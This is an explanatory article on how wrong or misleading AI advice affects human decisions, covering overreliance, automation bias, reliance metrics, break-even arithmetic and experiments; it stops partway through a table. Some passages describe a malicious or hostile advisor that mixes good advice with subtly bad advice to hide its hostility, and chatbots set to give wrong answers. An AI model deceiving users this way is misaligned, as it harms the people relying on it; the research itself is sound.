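# How inaccurate or misleading AI advice affects human decisions, and how such advice arises

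## What counts as bad advice and how its effect is measured

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists get such recommendations when they screen for breast cancer, and lenders get them when they decide on loans. Researchers have run many experiments to find out how people respond when the advice is wrong, and whether they would have decided better alone.

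People followed wrong automated advice before modern AI. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described pilots who flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine-warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

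Following wrong advice, as these pilots did, is called overreliance. Overreliance alone doesn't show how much harm the warning system does overall, since the system presumably catches real fires too, and pilots without one also make mistakes. Measuring the overall harm requires being clear about the kind of advisor and what it is compared with.

### Four kinds of bad advice

A doctor who gets 80 diagnoses in 100 right alone (the doctor's unaided accuracy) would get ten fewer right by copying every recommendation from an advisor that gets 70 right. The advisor could still be useful if its 70 include some of the 20 that the doctor misses and the doctor can tell its good advice from its bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If an advisor's errors are all random, nobody can pick them out, and the best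 policy is to always follow the advisor if it is more accurate than the person and never if it is less accurate. Systematic errors have a pattern that a person may learn to recognise. It is then better to judge case by case, and the person and the machine together may be more accurate than either alone.

An advisor no better than chance is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time when there are four options. Its recommendations carry no information. Following them moves users' accuracy towards chance, so the most skilled users lose the most and those who were already guessing lose nothing. People can encounter such an advisor even when the system behind it is fairly accurate overall. Schemmer and colleagues built a classifier that spotted fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, then chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that it was right on exactly half of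 them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Both this advisor and the doctor's are low-accuracy advisors, meaning that they are wrong often enough that following them leaves people worse off than deciding alone.

A consistently misleading advisor is wrong on nearly every case, or on every case of one kind. On yes-or-no questions, an advisor that is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one that is right 95% of the time, if the user knows it is usually wrong and does the opposite. A user who follows it without knowing this does far worse than chance. Errors confined to one kind of case are harder to notice. For example, a skin-lesion classifier might fail only on one uncommon cancer that makes up 5% of cases. Its accuracy would be 95%, but a doctor who always followed it would miss every one of those cancers. The cause could be a deployment fault, which is an unintended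 failure in how people train, configure, connect, update or use a system. For instance, somebody might swap two labels in a settings file.

An advisor is malicious if someone has built or altered it to cause bad decisions, however accurate it is overall. It might give good advice for months and fail only on the one decision that its maker cares about, so its track record alone can't establish whether it is malicious. Schemmer and colleagues mention a milder case, the financial advisor who pushes whichever product pays the largest bonus. The designer of such an advisor has no reason to help customers tell good recommendations from bad, and may leave out honest explanations. An attacker can also place errors where the user is least likely to look, whereas a fault produces them regardless of who is checking.

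### Advice with the task, or after a first answer

Experimenters mostly use one of two designs. In the concurrent design, the person sees the task and the advice together and gives a single answer. Researchers can then measure how accurate the final answers are and how often people agree with wrong advice. They cannot tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because they have no record of what each person would have answered without it.

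The sequential design adds a step before the advice, so participants give an initial answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. It comes from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Comparing the two answers lets researchers count harmful switches (from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice) and helpful switches (from a wrong answer to a right one after right advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

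Sequential experiments ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice, which changes how they use it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, and others saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* similarly found that people who judged a defendant's guilt before seeing an incorrect AI assessment were more accurate than people who saw the assessment first. Sequential experiments make up most of the literature that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so that literature probably understates how much wrong advice influences people who see it from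 the start.

### Why overreliance alone does not show harm

If 60% of participants answer a case incorrectly when given wrong advice, the advice may have done no damage, because 60% of people working alone might also get that case wrong. Cases that a model gets wrong may well be hard for people too. A control group that decides without advice shows how often people would get the case wrong anyway, and little else can show this in a concurrent experiment.

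In a sequential experiment, the first answer is an imperfect baseline for what a person would have decided without advice. Someone who knows that advice is coming may try less hard the first time, and a second look at a problem can change an answer even without advice. For this reason, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* included an unaided condition in an experiment where one group first had to decide alone and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their decision.

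The control group also has to do the same task in the same way as the group that gets advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who saw a misleading recommendation before making their own judgment scored below a group with no AI, as would be expected if the advice did harm. But the researchers warned against reading comparisons with the no-AI group as the pure effect of AI exposure, partly because that group did not go through the same review steps as the people who judged first. People in a better control group would also review their initial judgments, but without seeing any advice.

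Few studies compare decisions made with AI advice to decisions made without it. Raees and Papangelis found that only about five of their 22 studies measured the AI's effect on accuracy this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, argues that researchers should measure both assisted and unassisted performance, because a model's accuracy alone poorly predicts how well clinicians perform with it.

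### Measuring the response to right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for sequential experiments, and ten of the 22 reviewed studies use the first of them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate of helpful switches:

RAIR = helpful switches ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which right answers survive wrong advice:

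RSR = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 − RSR is the rate of harmful switches. They leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because an observer can't tell whether someone who keeps that answer is relying on the advice or on their own judgment.

In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the advice without explanations mostly kept their first answers, with a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found a similar tendency across ten datasets, regardless of whether the AI was right. The hotel participants' accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, a change too small to distinguish from none. Their fairly high RSR did not produce a gain in accuracy because the ratios describe how people respond in each situation and leave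 out how often each situation comes up.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, works with accuracy itself. Liu takes only the cases where the advice was wrong and computes three quantities:

- B⁻, the share of those cases that the person got right before seeing the advice
- CP⁻, the share that the person got right afterwards
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻, the change

A negative Δ⁻ means that people were less accurate after the wrong advice than before it. Unlike RSR, these measures include cases where the person was wrong from the start, which matters when comparing tasks. A low CP⁻ may only mean that the cases were hard, which B⁻ would show. When Liu applied the measures to published data, Δ⁻ was −17 percentage points for judgments about art and −7 for dermatology. A companion measure tracks performance over time for advisors whose quality changes partway through, as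 in a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed.

Liu also insists on reporting what happens when the advice is right. A person who ignores the advisor completely scores a perfect RSR and a Δ⁻ of zero but gets no benefit from the advice. In the art data, participants who did better under wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

### Ten cases

In an invented example of how the measures relate, one person answers ten yes-or-no questions, and the advisor is right on six.

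| Cases | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right | agreement |
| 4, 5 | wrong | right | right | helpful switches |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | good advice ignored |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | right answer kept |
| 8, 9 | right | wrong | wrong | harmful switches |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong before and after |

In cases 4, 5 and 6, the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The person switched to the advice in two of them, so RAIR is 2/3. In cases 7, 8 and 9, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The person kept the right answer in one of them, so RSR is 1/3.

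In the four cases with wrong advice, the person was right three times before the advice and once after it, so Liu's measures are B⁻ = 75%, CP⁻ = 25% and Δ⁻ = −50 percentage points. When nobody corrects a wrong answer after wrong advice, as is usual on yes-or-no questions, the size of the loss Δ⁻ equals B⁻ multiplied by the rate of harmful switches, here 75% × 2/3 = 50%.

Case 10 counts as overreliance, even though the advice did no harm there. The person ended up agreeing with wrong advice three times (cases 8, 9 and 10), so many studies would report overreliance of 75%, but the advice caused only two of the three wrong answers.

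The person had six right answers both before and after the advice. A researcher who reported only average accuracy would conclude that the advice had no effect, even though it changed two right answers to wrong ones and two wrong answers to right ones. If the advice caused two missed cancers and prevented two false alarms, the benefit to patients would not make up for the harm.

### Automation bias

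The same cancellation appears in early research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. The idea comes from aviation, where cockpit computers had taken over tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected the people monitoring them. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in airline-style "glass cockpits", used the term for errors that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information and weighing it. These can be commission errors, where the person follows a wrong directive, as the pilots who shut down the engine did, or omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

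Automation bias is narrower than overreliance because it applies only when people had other information they could have used to check the advice. The pilots had five other indicators, whereas a participant who accepts a wrong verdict on a hotel review may have had no good way to tell that it was wrong.

The psychologist Linda Skitka reported in *Automation* on a project for NASA that compared people with and without a computer aid. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

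Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors very well.

The students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about 11. Subtracting these scores from the totals shows that on the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided students got fewer than 6 right, while the unaided students got nearly all 12. The overall improvement of about 5 therefore combines a gain of about 11 with a loss of about 6.

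That improvement depends on the aid failing rarely. If people had kept treating it the same way, the gains and losses would have cancelled out once it failed on about one event in five.

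## The arithmetic of following unreliable advice

When a person answers any yes-or-no question, sees a recommendation, and then keeps or switches the answer, a short formula gives the point at which the gains and losses from the advice cancel out.

### The break-even accuracy

The formula needs four numbers:

- h, the person's unaided accuracy
- a, the advisor's accuracy
- c, the rate of helpful switches (RAIR)
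- w, the rate of harmful switches (1 − RSR)

It assumes that the person and the advisor make their errors independently. In other words, the person is right equally often on the cases that the advisor gets right and on the cases that it gets wrong. There are then four kinds of case:

| First answer | Advice | Share of all cases | Share of these that end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | ha | all |
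| right | wrong | h(1 − a) | 1 − w |
| wrong | right | (1 − h)a | c |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − h)(1 − a) | none |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

final accuracy = h + a(1 − h)c − (1 − a)hw

The term a(1 − h)c is the gain from helpful switches and (1 − a)hw is the loss from harmful ones. *Beyond AI advice* uses an equivalent formula. The gain equals the loss when the advisor's accuracy is

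break-even accuracy = hw ÷ (hw + (1 − h)c)

Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone, accepts half of the useful corrections and gives in to 30% of the wrong ones. The advisor's break-even accuracy is then 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.15), or about 58%. This person's accuracy rises to about 78% with an advisor that is right 80% of the time and falls to about 63% with one that is right 40% of the time.

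This person benefits even from some advisors less accurate than themselves, because they accept right advice more readily than wrong advice. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong switches at the same rate s in both situations, and the formula simplifies to h + s(a − h). Their final accuracy then lies between their own and the advisor's, so the advisor helps only if it is more accurate than they are.

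How often someone follows advice is a much weaker guide to the accuracy of their decisions than which advice they follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an advisor that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows its advice in two thirds of cases. If the person rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, they get every case right. If they reject only correct recommendations, they get a third of the cases right.

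### Art and dermatology

Liu's reanalysis of the art and dermatology experiments gives real values for h, c and w. The art experiment had 244 non-expert participants. In the dermatology experiment, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Participants in both experiments made 24 judgments each, and the advice was wrong on five of them.

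| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right (h) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Helpful switches (c) | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Harmful switches (w) | 33.4% | 14.9% |
| Predicted loss under wrong advice (hw) | 17.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Observed loss, with 95% interval | 17.2 points (14.3 to 20.2) | 7.1 points (5.3 to 9.0) |
| Break-even accuracy (illustrative) | about 53% | about 61% |

The predictions are close to the observed loss, but this is an easy test because w and the loss come from the same answers. The match mainly confirms that few people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after wrong advice.

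Wrong advice harmed the dermatologists less than half as much as it harmed the art participants, yet the dermatologists needed a more accurate advisor for the benefits of advice to offset the harm. Because they rarely changed their answers, they also rejected about nine in ten useful corrections. People in both experiments switched no more readily to right advice than to wrong advice.

The break-even figures are only illustrative because h comes from the five cases with wrong advice, whereas helpful switches happen on the other 19. If the dermatologists had got 70% of those 19 right without advice, the advisor would have had fewer errors to correct, and the break-even accuracy would be about 72%. The formula also counts all errors equally. If a harmful switch does three times as much harm as a helpful switch prevents, the dermatologists' break-even accuracy rises from 61% to 82%, which is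 above the 79% that both advisors achieved.

### How far real errors and real users depart from the formula

In practice, people's errors and an AI's errors are not independent, because many cases that are hard for an AI are also hard for people. In the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* pooled, the AI was right on 77% of cases. On 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, and on 13% the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. So people's initial answers were right on about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but on only about 57% of those that it got wrong.

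Assuming independence makes little difference to the average gain. People in those datasets accepted 34% of the useful corrections and 20% of the wrong ones. Useful corrections were available in 21% of cases and wrong ones in 13%, which gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 if we assume independence. The study's estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a smaller gain, about 3 points, so the formula is a rough guide even without that assumption.

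The rates c and w tend to move together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Between the first and the fourth, the share of right recommendations that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of wrong ones they followed rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Overall accuracy still improved, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. Had people behaved the same way with an AI that was right on only 25% of trials, their accuracy would have fallen from about 50% to 46%. A design that improves accuracy in tests with a good advisor can therefore make a bad advisor more harmful.

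Users can protect themselves by following an advisor less as it gets worse, and they do this to some extent, but not reliably. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people depended on the automation less as its reliability fell. Below a reliability of about 75%, they sometimes kept depending on it when they would have done better to ignore it. That 75% can't be a universal threshold, because the accuracy at which advice starts to help depends on how good people are at the task and how they respond to advice.

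### Doing the opposite of what a wrong advisor recommends

When the advisor is always wrong (a = 0), the formula gives h(1 − w), so a person who follows every recommendation will get everything wrong. On yes-or-no questions, a user who knew the advisor was always wrong could get everything right by doing the opposite.

The harm from a consistently misleading advisor therefore depends on the user not knowing that it is misleading. A user who thinks the advisor is equally likely to be always right or always wrong learns nothing from a recommendation. But one case with a known answer would show which it is, and the user could then be right every time by either following the advice or doing the opposite. People are most at risk when they find out late, or never, whether their decisions were right.

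Inverting the advice works much less well when there are many options. With four options, knowing that a recommendation is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. With 20 options, the chance rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. An advisor that is always right would give the answer however many options there were. Inverting still works well if the errors follow a pattern that the user can undo, such as two swapped labels.

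Advice that is probably hostile can still be worth following if the person has little idea of the answer. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed two kinds of chess advisor, one trained to help the player win and one trained to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one they had. The paper used a simpler game to show when it makes sense to follow such an advisor blindly. In this game, a prize is behind one of N doors, and only the advisor knows which one.

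Let p be the chance that the advisor is friendly. A friendly advisor points to the prize and a hostile one to an empty door, so a player who follows the advice wins with probability p. A random guess among N doors wins with probability 1/N, so following the advice is better whenever p is greater than 1/N. With 100 doors and a 5% chance of a friendly advisor, following the advice raises the chance of winning from 1% to 5%, even though the advisor is 95% likely to be hostile. When p is below 1/N, the player should pick any door except the recommended one, which with two doors means picking the other one.

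The threshold is low only because the player is so likely to lose without the advice. A doctor who diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and can't judge the advice would need to be more than 80% sure that the advisor was friendly before following the advice blindly. The empty doors are also all equally bad, whereas a hostile medical advisor could recommend the most dangerous of several wrong treatments.

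A hostile advisor would also have reason not to be wrong every time. Miller and colleagues point out that obviously bad chess moves would reveal its hostility. It would do better to mix good moves with ones that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. A player who always did the opposite would then often reject good moves.

### How a more accurate aid can lower accuracy

According to the break-even formula, a person who can't tell right advice from wrong still gains from an advisor that is more accurate than they are. An older argument reaches a different conclusion. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a late-1980s paper that went online in 2013, imagined a user who is right 60% of the time alone and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, regardless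 of whether they are right. After rejecting one, the user has less time left for the problem and solves only 40% of the remaining cases. The result is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The user would be right 60% of the time by ignoring the aid and 70% by always accepting its advice, but is right only 55% of the time by considering it. Under these assumptions, the aid would have to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth considering.

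This result is due to the loss of time. If rejecting advice did not make the user worse at the task, accuracy would be 65%, between the user's and the aid's. The sequential experiments described earlier avoid this loss because participants answer before they see the advice. In ordinary work, the recommendation is often there from the start, and checking it takes time the user could have spent on the problem.

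People's own accuracy can also fall because they put in less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which this happened when people saw confident AI predictions. Lower effort does little harm when those predictions are right. If they are wrong, people are less prepared to notice, and measuring their unaided accuracy in a separate session would overstate how accurate their own judgment is when they make the decision.

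The other questionable assumption is that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Lehner and colleagues defended it by arguing that a less accurate problem-solver should not be able to judge a more accurate one before working on the problem. That seems too strong, since a user may know things about a case that the aid doesn't. The evidence is mixed. People in the ten pooled datasets accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice, but the art and dermatology participants did not.

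Accuracy improves if the user can tell right recommendations from wrong ones even moderately well. If the user accepts 70% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy rises from 55% to 66%, despite the lost time. A user who accepts 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones reaches 68% with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, which is better than either the user or the aid alone.

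Lehner and colleagues also considered an aid that is correct whenever the user would have been. They found that this overlap made little difference, but they compared it with the case in which the user loses time. For a moderately discriminating user who keeps the full 60% accuracy after rejecting advice, the overlap lowers the result from about 74% to 67%, which is below what the aid achieves alone.

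### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can do further damage if the user is unaware of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI work from independent evidence.

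Suppose the doctor and the AI are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, and the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. The AI's agreement then adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent source will believe the probability is 83.1% and may start a treatment the patient probably doesn't need. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

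The same six researchers later worked out what this does to accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, represent the evidence about a question as a pool of cues, each of which points unreliably towards yes or no. The worker sees some of the cues and the AI sees some. Their model has three main quantities:

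- τ, the capability of the worker (τ_H) or the AI (τ_A), which grows with the number of cues it has
- λ, the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's cues that the worker also has
- β, the weight that the worker gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value

Alone, the worker or the AI is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A worker who neglects the overlap adds β times the AI's evidence to her own and is right with probability

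Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) ÷ √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)) )

The term 2λ is the penalty for double-counting. When a shared cue is misleading, she counts it twice, and it can outweigh good evidence that only she has. The AI makes her less accurate if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough that τ_A is less than τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β.

A worker who is right 76% of the time alone, already has 90% of the AI's cues, and gives the AI full weight can become less accurate as the AI improves. As the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%, hers falls from 76% to about 75%, because a more capable AI gives her more evidence to double-count. As the AI improves further, its new information begins to make up for this, and she is back to 76% when the AI reaches about 74%. The loss in this example is only about one percentage point, but workers who give the AI too much weight would lose more.

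A worker who correctly allowed for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's would never lose accuracy by seeing the AI's evidence. If she doesn't allow for it correctly, giving the AI too little weight can partly correct the error by reducing the double-counting, but she then gains less from a good AI.

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the main sample of 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, even though the workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. The overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The researchers ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely but couldn't tell how much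 of it they took into account.

If workers give the AI's advice a weight of 0.285, it can make them less accurate only when the overlap exceeds about 0.86, many times the overlap the researchers found. ChatBench is therefore evidence that workers underused good advice, but it doesn't show that correlation neglect made anyone less accurate.

The problem is more likely in radiology, where doctor and AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. They concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, cases should usually go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

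Combining human and algorithmic judgments can reduce accuracy even when both come with good confidence estimates. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers people and algorithms whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. It proves that any fixed rule for turning two such probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two sources, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same source.

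An invented set of ten patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

Suppose two calibrated sources assess the same ten patients. Each gives a probability of 80% to five patients, four of whom have the disease, and 40% to the other five, two of whom have it. Each source alone would diagnose seven patients correctly. They disagree about two patients, neither of whom has the disease. Following the more confident source gets both of these wrong and gives six correct diagnoses overall, as does averaging the two probabilities. In this example, a source's 80% prediction is wrong exactly when the other source gives 40%, a pattern that can't be detected from either source's record alone.

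Peng and colleagues note that a source can safely overrule the other when it is completely certain, so a workable arrangement is to let one source decide and have the other correct only obvious mistakes. Other arrangements are guaranteed to work only if the two sources' errors are independent or there is data on how often each is right when they disagree. An organisation can collect this data by recording people's answers before they see the advice, then checking both the answers and the advice against the outcome.

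## Experiments with the general public and wrong AI answers

The harm from wrong advice depends on how readily people accept it and how often they would have been right without it. Since 2024, four research groups have tested this on students and paid online volunteers, most of whom did not know how often the advice was wrong. The tasks were logic puzzles, film trivia, spotting liars and identifying military targets.

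### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In a Wharton School working paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

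In the first study, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

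These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because people often come up with these wrong answers on their own. The drop of 14.3 percentage points below the unaided group is a better measure. People skipped the chatbot on nearly half the puzzles, so the drop when they did consult it was probably closer to 27 points.

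The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, slightly more than those without it. Its right answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt, partly because people working alone got most of the puzzles wrong, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. Assuming people responded to its answers the same way, a chatbot would have lowered their overall accuracy only if it was right on fewer than about 36% of the puzzles.

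Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than those without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability were less likely to.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

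In the second study, 485 people had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice also did worse under the limit:

- When the chatbot had the right answer, their accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3%.
- When it had the wrong answer, their accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

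When given correct advice, these people did better in 30 seconds than people without the chatbot did in unlimited time. The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as before (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). But noticing a wrong answer helped less when time was short. In Shaw and Nave's pooled studies, people under time pressure who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time.

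The third study tested whether rewards and immediate feedback would make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers.

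| | No chatbot | Right advice | Wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14.3 points |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy under wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they raised unaided accuracy even more, so the loss from wrong advice grew from about 12 to about 19 percentage points. This increase could be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Still, there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss. They seem to have improved people's puzzle-solving in general, and people who could solve more puzzles alone had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. The same people got both pay and feedback, so the study can't separate their effects.

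### Film questions and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The main outcome was how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

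In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the same model. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with access to the recorded answers declined 3%.

The other three experiments also measured accuracy and added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. People chose whether to see the AI's answer in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

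| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without money, wrong answers rose from about 55% of all responses to about 89%. Roughly half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and half from people who would otherwise have been right. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

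People may have needed little knowledge of their own to get 10% right with AI. The researchers used 18 recorded AI answers, three per question, and two of them would count as correct under the scoring key. One described a green turtle, and the key accepts "green" for a cartoon turtle. The other described a white uniform with blue trim, and the key accepts "white" for the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform. Someone who copied every recorded answer could therefore have scored about 11%.

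Offering people money had a limited effect in Study 2. Those offered money asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without money. Accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17% when money was offered, still well below the 33% that people achieved with money and no AI. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know" and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of the weakening in any of the three experiments.

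These results show how people respond to an AI that is nearly always wrong. Current assistants are wrong much less often, even on these questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but were often right on the others.

### Spotting liars with three qualities of advisor

Participants in both sets of experiments described so far were not told how accurate the AI was. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared people who knew their advisor's accuracy with people who did not. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. A random guess is right a third of the time.

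The researchers had a system based on GPT-4 guess the truthful contestant in 132 transcripts, and it was right on 56%. They then chose sets of five transcripts on which it had been right once, twice or three times, to create an inferior advisor (20% accurate), an average one (40%) and a superior one (60%). Participants made their own guesses for one set, then saw the AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. A right final guess could earn them $3.

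| Advisor's accuracy | Participants knew it? | Right before advice | Right after advice | Switched to the AI's guess |
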